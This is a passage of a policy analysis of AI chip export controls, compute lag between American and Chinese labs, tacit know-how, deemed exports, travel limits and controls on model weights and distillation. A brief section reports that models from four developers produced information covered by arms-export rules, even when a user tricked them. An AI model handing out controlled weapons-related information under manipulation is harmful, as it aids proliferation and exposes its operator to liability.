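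In the meantime, the administration halted exports to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The formal rule change (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

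Few H200 chips have reached mainland China. In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

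According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had just stopped shipping them, without explaining why, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in three months. The halt may not last, because Nvidia announced it during the eleven days when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was out of office, and he has since returned and still argues for selling to China. The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips there.

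Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November makes this harder. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The January rule covers chips of up to 21,000 units each, so the threshold equals about 570 of the strongest of them. DeepSeek-AI's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought a frontier-sized run would take 50,000 newer chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the controls, said the November rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical shipments.

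### How long a lead would last after chips arrived

Under the compute lag formula, doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by about 2.4 months, whether it starts with a half or a twentieth of the leaders' compute. This allows a rough estimate of how much the H200 sales could help. DeepSeek-AI has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Another 10,000 would give a company of that size 50% more, and shorten its lag by about six weeks if it used them all for training. The full allowance of 100,000 would give it six times as many chips as it started with, more than enough to close a fourfold shortage.

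The table shows what would be left after a follower got as much compute as the leaders and had time to use it.

| Reading of the evidence | Lag from compute | Delay from know-how | Lag with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenfold shortage explains everything | about 8 months | 0 | 0 |
| central estimate | about 5 months | about 2 months | about 2 months |
| private tests give the true lag | about 5 months | about 7 months | about 7 months |

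If know-how adds no delay, the lead depends entirely on the controls, and their effect ends soon after the chips arrive. The follower still has to install the chips and complete a training run, which might take three months. In that case, a government would have to keep the controls for as long as it wants the lead, and every smuggled chip would reduce that lead.

If know-how adds seven months, the follower would stay well behind for a time even with equal compute, and a government could relax the controls without losing the whole lead at once. The know-how delay would shrink as the follower's engineers gained practice. Meta's new research group is a rough guide to how fast that can happen. It had plenty of chips from the start and took nine months to produce a competitive model. A follower in China might need longer, because hiring people from the leading laboratories would be harder for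 it than for Meta.

Controls probably don't account for all of the compute lag either. ABC News's *What to know* article cites the International Energy Agency's finding that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. Most Chinese laboratories could not match that spending even if they could buy any chip. Part of the shortage has also been China's own choice since Beijing began restricting imports. The controls therefore probably cause less than five months of the lag, but nobody can say how much less without knowing what Chinese companies would have bought.

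### Fewer chips, fewer experiments

The analysis so far has treated the delays from chip shortages and missing know-how as separate. But a laboratory short of chips also gets less practice training models, so the controls may cause some of the know-how delay. That part would outlast the controls, because the laboratory would still need time to gain experience after getting the chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders' methods improve sixfold a year and a laboratory short of chips finds improvements at half that pace, or about 2.4-fold a year. Its methods then fall behind by another factor of 2.4 each year, which adds about three months to its lag. If it can get half of the missing improvements from published papers, the lag grows by about a month and a half a year. In either case, the lag grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

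The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. In 2026 Liang still saw a small gap in people, which he blamed on the shortage of compute. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes an older remark of his that Chinese companies need twice the computing power for the same results, and up to four times when data efficiency is included. Anthropic uses this as evidence that chips are the main constraint, but a laboratory that needs four times as much compute for the same result is using worse methods or data, or perhaps worse machines. If methods and data explain the whole factor of four, the formula gives a know-how delay of about five months. Liang's 2026 remarks imply a smaller gap, so Chinese engineers may have learned a good deal despite the controls. Neither statement is a measurement, and he has had reasons to emphasise his need for chips.

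However, the measured lag has stayed roughly level since 2025. Anthropic cites an Epoch AI analysis that found American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese laboratories threefold. If those rates had continued, then according to the formula the lag from compute would have grown by about 1.8 months a year, or about three and a half months between January 2025 and December 2026. Any loss of experience would have widened the lag further.

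Followers could have had a growing disadvantage that was hidden by other changes. They may have distilled more, and they could copy methods that others had published. The leaders may also have stopped enlarging their final runs, as Jared Kaplan's account of Claude's training suggests. A shortage of experiments probably matters less to a laboratory that is copying the leader than to one trying to overtake it, since the leader has already run the experiments that failed. Such a shortage could plausibly slow followers, but the public data don't show that the effect is large.

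If the estimated effect of tacit knowledge is large, the rule on remote access matters more than it seems to, because limits on renting chips cut off experience as well as compute. A team that rents chips in another country gets almost the same practice from a training run as it would at home. It chooses the data, watches the loss and decides when to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. It mainly misses learning how to keep the machines running, since the data centre does that.

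### Whether scarcity makes engineers more efficient

The chip shortage may also have led Chinese engineers to learn how to use chips more efficiently, which American engineers had less need to do. This became the usual explanation for DeepSeek-AI's success in January 2025. Its V3 model used several new methods that made training and running a model cheaper, and the company sold access to R1 for roughly 4 percent of what OpenAI charged for o1. Some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing the company to be inventive.

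The price is poor evidence of training efficiency, because it also depends on how much profit each company wants. DeepSeek-AI was also an odd example of a laboratory short of chips. It had acquired Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, according to Anthropic's comment, so it was much better supplied than most Chinese laboratories. If shortage alone produced good methods, the laboratories with the fewest chips should have found the most good methods.

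Companies with plenty of chips have become more efficient too. The sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for frontier models, most of which came from companies with large budgets. Meta reported its tenfold gain while it was building a gigawatt data centre. A company that halves the compute needed for one model can train a better one or run more experiments, so it has a reason to improve efficiency however many chips it owns.

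Scarcity probably affects which problems engineers choose. A laboratory that can't get more chips has a stronger reason to rewrite the step that uses them most, as Chinese teams did with attention. But the resulting methods are also useful to laboratories with plenty of chips. Rhodium Group argued that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek-AI's techniques and keep their large compute budgets. DeepSeek-AI made the techniques easy to adopt by publishing them.

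A follower with a quarter of the leaders' chips could make up for the shortage through efficiency alone only if its methods were, and remained, four times as efficient as theirs. A follower that publishes its best ideas can't keep such an advantage for long. But it runs fewer experiments for as long as the shortage lasts, so scarcity probably slows learning on balance. Liang's behaviour supports this judgement, since he spent 2026 trying to raise money for chips even though he had more reason than most to praise doing more with less.

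### What each side assumes about know-how

#### Controls preserve the lead

In a comment to the Commerce Department in April 2025, Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. It mainly argued that controls become more useful over time, because Chinese laboratories would be stuck with older chips while American ones moved to newer generations. By 2027, it said, training could cost Chinese laboratories ten times as much. With equal budgets, they would then have a tenth of the compute, a gap of about eight months by the formula.

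This argument assumes that the know-how for training models is a weak barrier. Anthropic describes China's people and money as substantial and compute as the bottleneck, so on this view a lack of chips keeps Chinese laboratories from the frontier. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a similar assumption in June 2026 when he told senators that the American lead "has to be sustained".

The argument also depends on chipmaking know-how being a strong barrier, because otherwise China would soon replace the chips it can't buy. Anthropic's figures support this for the period up to 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 performed slightly more calculations per watt than Nvidia's A100 of 2020. Five years later, Huawei's 910C performed half as many per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips, but the hardware comparison doesn't depend on its motives.

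#### Controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He wants American companies to sell there, within limits, so that customers keep depending on American technology. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he has also said restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia has an obvious interest in these sales, since Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion.

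Huang's case rests on learning by doing in factories. Protected customers give Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, a steady stream of orders, and the factories gain practice with each batch of chips. The important measure is yield, the share of chips that come out without defects. Anthropic's comment says the yield of Huawei's 910B stayed flat at 20 percent from 2020 to 2025. Within a few months of that comment, Rhodium Group cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the yield on its Ascend line from 20 to 40 percent. The two figures may refer to different chips, but they support opposite conclusions about whether the factories were learning.

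Events since then support Huang's prediction about substitutes. DeepSeek-AI reportedly thought a workable Chinese alternative was years away, but only a year and a half later Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. However, Chinese investment in chipmaking was already large, and Beijing would have wanted its own chips even without a ban, so we can't tell how much of the progress the controls caused.

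His proposal to sell China more chips seems less convincing than his diagnosis. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held the chips back, so the offer did little to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Selling more chips in 2022 might have worked better, but after four years of controls Beijing has good reason to think Washington could cut off supplies again.

#### Rhodium Group's doubts about both

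Rhodium Group questions whether controls can stop China from making advanced chips. Chinese factories can't buy the newest lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, but they can use older machines to print each layer in several passes, as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung once did. This method is slower and produces more defects, but Chinese engineers can improve at it with practice. When Rhodium Group wrote, foreign companies were still servicing machines in Chinese factories, and they argued that Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly replace them if they left.

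The firm is equally doubtful that DeepSeek-AI made controls pointless. It treats better methods as an addition to compute, not a substitute. It also points out that American policy had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback, so showing that controls encourage substitutes doesn't by itself show that they fail. It is more useful to compare the delay the controls cause with the time SMIC needs to learn.

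This assumes that know-how spreads fairly easily in both industries, through published methods in AI and through trained engineers in chipmaking. If so, the lead over China depends mostly on who has more good chips, and it shrinks as Chinese chip factories gain experience.

Rhodium Group also reported that American officials expected the controls to have more visible effects once Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China can't buy, became the standard elsewhere in 2026. At the end of that year, the best Chinese model was about three months behind on a general index. There was no clear sign that the gap had widened, although one forecast has it reaching nine months. This is weak evidence against the officials' expectation, but leading companies may have used much of their new capacity for experiments and for serving customers, and the benefits could show up later.

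The H200s in Hong Kong could provide a better test. If Beijing lets them into the mainland, Chinese laboratories will gain a large amount of compute on a known date. Their lag should shrink within one or two training runs if chips were the main barrier, and more slowly if their engineers also lack practice using that many chips.

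## Controls on people, technical data and model weights

Chip controls affect know-how only indirectly, by limiting how much practice a lagging laboratory gets. Governments also restrict know-how and finished models directly, through rules on what a company may tell a foreign colleague, where engineers may work or travel, and who may receive a model's weights. If missing know-how delays a strong Chinese laboratory by about two months, rules that fully protected that know-how would preserve about two months of the lead, compared with about five for the chip shortage.

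### What export law means by technology

In export law, "technology" means information. Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses: "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, which is closer to tacit knowledge.

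Governments that follow this definition control information only if it belongs to a product on a control list and is "required" for the performance that put the product there. A recipe for one step in making an advanced chip can meet these conditions, because advanced chips are on the American list. A learning-rate schedule probably would not meet them, because the same schedule helps train models of every kind. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms mostly would not meet them either, even when the finished model is on a list.

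Training data is easier to classify once someone has selected and labelled it for one purpose, as many arms manufacturers do. Text used to pretrain a general-purpose model suits almost any use, so it is among the hardest data to control. Brockmann warns that controlling every widely useful dataset and model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

Governments can also stop unlisted exports that are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is under no such embargo, so this shared rule would not stop a company from sending training methods to a Chinese laboratory.

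The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also exempts unclassified information from control once someone has made it public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is submitting a manuscript to a journal that will publish it if it is accepted. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in *Just Security*, explains that the exemption exists because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research.

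The exemption covers most of what the open laboratories have taught their competitors, including Marin's account of its failed repairs and Microsoft's unusual learning-rate schedule. It also covers unpublished results of fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. If a company decides to keep the results to itself, they become subject to the regulations, but it doesn't necessarily need a licence to export them. BIS puts items that aren't on any list into a residual class called EAR99, which companies can send to most foreign customers without a licence. A secret recipe for training a language model probably belongs in that class.

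### Telling a foreign colleague

If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. The rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. Collins found the same among the laser builders.

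An American chip company needs a licence to explain a controlled production step to an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. It would not need one if she were a permanent resident. An American AI laboratory could probably tell such an employee the settings of a training run without a licence, because those settings are not required for any listed product.

The American rules used to come closer to covering skill. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person released technology by applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". But BIS said in the Federal Register (2015) that it had long applied this clause only to work that revealed controlled technology to foreigners. BIS rewrote its definitions in the Federal Register (2016), and the current text lists as releases only inspection that reveals technology and spoken or written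 exchanges.

Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021) still counts practice under the guidance of people who know a technology as a way of releasing it, but the current regulation has no such wording. Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists to measure sapphire through this kind of guided practice. An engineer who rescues a training run by good judgement, without explaining it to anyone, has not obviously released anything.

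AI laboratories do face one deemed-export problem. Their foreign staff can use internal models that lack the safeguards of the public versions, and might get controlled information out of them, such as the design of a radar component. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under these plans, a company screens its staff, logs their use of internal models, trains them in export rules and audits the results. The logs could show that somebody had copied a file or asked a suspicious question, but not what an engineer had learned by watching a colleague.

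### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The closest thing to a control on skill dates from October 2022, when the Commerce Department announced, along with its first chip controls, that "US persons" needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term includes American companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The department's general rule on what Americans may do abroad deals with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence, so this extended a weapons control to a commercial industry.

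An American engineer could break the chip rule by repairing a Japanese machine with Japanese parts, even without handing over any documents. The rule therefore applies whether or not the engineer's knowledge is, or could be, written down.

Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Those whose work the rule covered had to give up either their jobs or their American citizenship unless they could get a licence. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, later gave up his citizenship, according to press reports. If so, his skill stayed in China and the United States could no longer use his citizenship to restrict his work there. In October 2023 the US government exempted Americans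 who work for companies based in the United States or in many friendly countries, so the rule then applied mainly to those working for Chinese firms.

Nobody has separated the effect of losing these people from the effect of losing American machines, which the same controls cut off. If the reported rise in SMIC's yield is right, Chinese chipmakers kept learning, though they might have learned faster with American help. But American engineers had worked beside Chinese colleagues for years before the rule, and their colleagues kept what they had already learned.

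A similar rule for AI training would affect few people. Researchers who leave American laboratories for Chinese ones are often Chinese citizens, and the rule would apply to them abroad only if they had become American citizens or permanent residents. DeepSeek-AI also seems to have developed most of its skill in-house. The rule would have been more useful in chipmaking in, say, 2005, when Chinese factories depended more on foreign engineers.

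### Weights and access to finished models

Model weights are easier to define in law than know-how because they are a file. The diffusion rule of January 2025 included the first US control on weights. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies never had to comply because the Trump administration did not enforce the rule.

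The threshold would have become outdated, since by Kaplan's account most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. To cover frontier models, a government would have to control weights according to what a model can do, which is harder to measure and easier to dispute.

A follower that stole a leader's weights would have that model at once, though it still couldn't train the next one, and leaders replace their best models every few months. It could also distil the stolen model more effectively than a customer could, because it would see word probabilities that customers can't. Weights are therefore worth guarding whether the know-how behind them is secret, tacit or already widespread.

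Enforcement is difficult because, as Brockmann points out, officials rarely see transfers of software and technology and have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. Even the largest K2-Horizon model fits on a portable drive. Licensing rules do little to stop theft, so the developer's own security matters more. The rules mainly let prosecutors bring charges afterwards.

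#### The June 2026 withdrawal

When the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement for foreign users of Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

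The episode shows that a rule about nationality is hard to apply to an online service. Just Security notes that users can falsify their location and hide their identity, so a company can't reliably tell which of them are foreign. A company that must exclude every foreign person may have to shut the service down for everyone.

The withdrawal protected little know-how, because customers had never had access to the weights or the training methods. It cut them off from the models' answers and from agents that could write training code. Followers that relied on either were delayed by at most 19 days, and they could shorten the delay by using another company's model.

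#### Measures against distillation

Governments could try to treat a model's answers as controlled technology. Just Security argues that American law already allows this, since it applies to information produced by either a person or a machine. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information that probably falls under American arms-export rules in at least one category of defence equipment. The company running the model would probably count as the exporter, and could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

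Controls based on the content of a model's answers would cover the design of a guidance system. But they would miss almost all the material that followers collect to distil a model, because it is mostly solved mathematics problems, working programs and transcripts of agents at work, none of which belongs to a listed product.

Restricting access fits the problem better. Anthropic blocked fraudulent accounts, and companies now often hide their models' reasoning. Listing a company under export controls has not been enough on its own. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need licences for American goods and technology, but American agencies still accuse the company of distilling GPT-5.5. It is also unclear whether using a chatbot online counts as receiving an export.

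China may restrict distillation for its own reasons. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September report that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude. If Beijing objects to Chinese data leaving the country, its regulators can act against these companies more easily than American officials can.

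### What Beijing thinks its people know

China has gone further than the United States in controlling people. It has long restricted foreign travel by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information (BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*, 2026), and by nuclear scientists and senior researchers at public institutions (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*). By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also needed approval to travel abroad, according to sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

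In September officials widened the limits again. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The measures are not a total ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone on the list.

Under exit rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken its technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. It can also bar citizens who commit crimes abroad that harm national security from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech* (2026), saw the rules as a sign that China is serious about keeping "key tech and technical knowledge"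 at home. In response to public concern, China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

In April 2026 Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, and Meta had to undo the deal. Manus built its agent on top of other companies' models, so Beijing evidently wants to keep more than the ability to train frontier models.

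The limits on families are the most revealing, because an engineer could send a secret abroad in an encrypted message without leaving Beijing. Requiring permission for a husband or a child makes more sense if officials fear that the engineer will emigrate. The Chinese government has also let DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot AI publish weights and a good deal of their methods, so it seems to believe that the people are harder to replace than the documents.

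The limits may have other explanations. Officials may worry that foreign governments will pressure travelling executives, or may simply be extending their usual control of state companies to private ones. Like high pay, the limits are evidence only of what somebody believes about know-how. That belief fits with Liang Wenfeng's remark to investors that almost no gap in people remains between China and the United States. Beijing would have less reason to keep its engineers away from American employers if it thought they had little to offer.

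### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States, the European Union and Japan joined Russia in setting up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid these scientists to do civilian research. The American government ran other programmes with the same purpose.

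Some evidence suggests that the money helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber reported in 2005 on a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to. The question was hypothetical, and scientists on Western grants had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

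The grant programmes did not reach everyone. According to Dennis's *The Less Apparent Component*, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers to make the specialised electronics for fast-acting detonators. The evidence came from an International Atomic Energy Agency report of November 2011 and commentary on it. Danilenko denied having worked on Iran's nuclear programme. If the account is right, one scientist the programmes missed was enough to pass on the skill. Dennis adds that Iran might have developed the detonators alone, and that without a test it could not know whether it had a working device.

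AI researchers have much better alternatives than Russian physicists had in the 1990s. A modest grant could keep a physicist who had not been paid for months, but no government will outbid a company that offers signing bonuses of $100 million. Governments can, however, offer permanent residence, which employers can't. The closest modern equivalent of the Moscow centre may therefore be a quick and reliable route to residence for engineers who have worked on frontier training runs.

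### Sending skill to the follower

The greatest drawback of restricting foreign researchers is that they may take their skills to a competitor. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of communist ties. The US government then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that the classified information he knew would go out of date, and let him leave for China in 1955. The information was out of date by then, but he still knew how to build rockets and run a research programme, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. China also had Soviet help with its first missiles, so historians can't say how much time Qian saved.

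An American AI laboratory that excluded foreign staff would run the same risk on a larger scale. Just Security notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the American AI workforce in key technical fields, and favours control plans partly because companies can adopt them without excluding anyone. Chinese companies already recruit from American laboratories, and engineers who lost access to interesting work would have more reason to accept their offers.

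Licensing delays harm a company even if no employees leave, because it loses some of the shared learning that the restriction was meant to protect. An engineer waiting for a licence can't watch the training run, and colleagues can't ask for that engineer's opinion when the training loss jumps.

Beijing's limits have a similar drawback. According to InternetUA, they may force ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also suggests that the measures could backfire. Someone who leaves straight after university takes little know-how abroad but acquires it at a foreign laboratory. China would lose the skill that person would have built up at home, and the loss would take years to show.

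### Secrets or skill

The table gives a judgement of how well each tool would work if the leaders' advantage consists of secrets or if it consists of tacit skill.

| Tool | If the advantage is secrets | If it is tacit skill |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for technical data | could work, but only if governments put training methods on a control list | fails, because there is no document to license |
| Deemed-export rules | limit who hears the secret, though permanent residents are exempt | mostly fail, and may push skilled people out |
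| Limits on working for foreign companies | weak, since one message can pass on a secret | can work before the follower's staff have learned the skill |
| Travel and exit limits | weak, for the same reason | can work, but encourage people to leave early |
| Pay, grants and residence rights | weak, because one leak is enough | the best fit |
| Controls on weights | protect a finished model for as long as it is worth stealing | same |
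| Limits on access to a model | slow distillation and the use of agents | same |

As of late 2026, American policy lacks the control needed in the first row. The law can cover a written secret, but no control list includes general-purpose training methods. Adding one would be difficult because officials would have to describe the method well enough for companies to recognise it, and a detailed public description would reveal the secret. A broad entry, such as "methods for training large models", would also cover ordinary work at hundreds of companies and universities.

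A control of this kind might not be worth much even if officials could write it. Suppose that one secret method saves a leader 30 percent more compute than a follower's best method, so that the follower needs 1.3 times as much. If the leaders' effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the secret is worth:

ln 1.3 / ln 30 = 0.077 years, or a little under a month

The know-how delay of about two months is equivalent to needing 1.8 times as much compute, which is the effect of slightly more than two such secrets. If the leaders had five that the followers had neither matched nor offset with methods of their own, the delay would be between four and five months. That is still within the plausible range, but the delay would shrink unless the leaders replaced their secrets as fast as followers rediscovered them.
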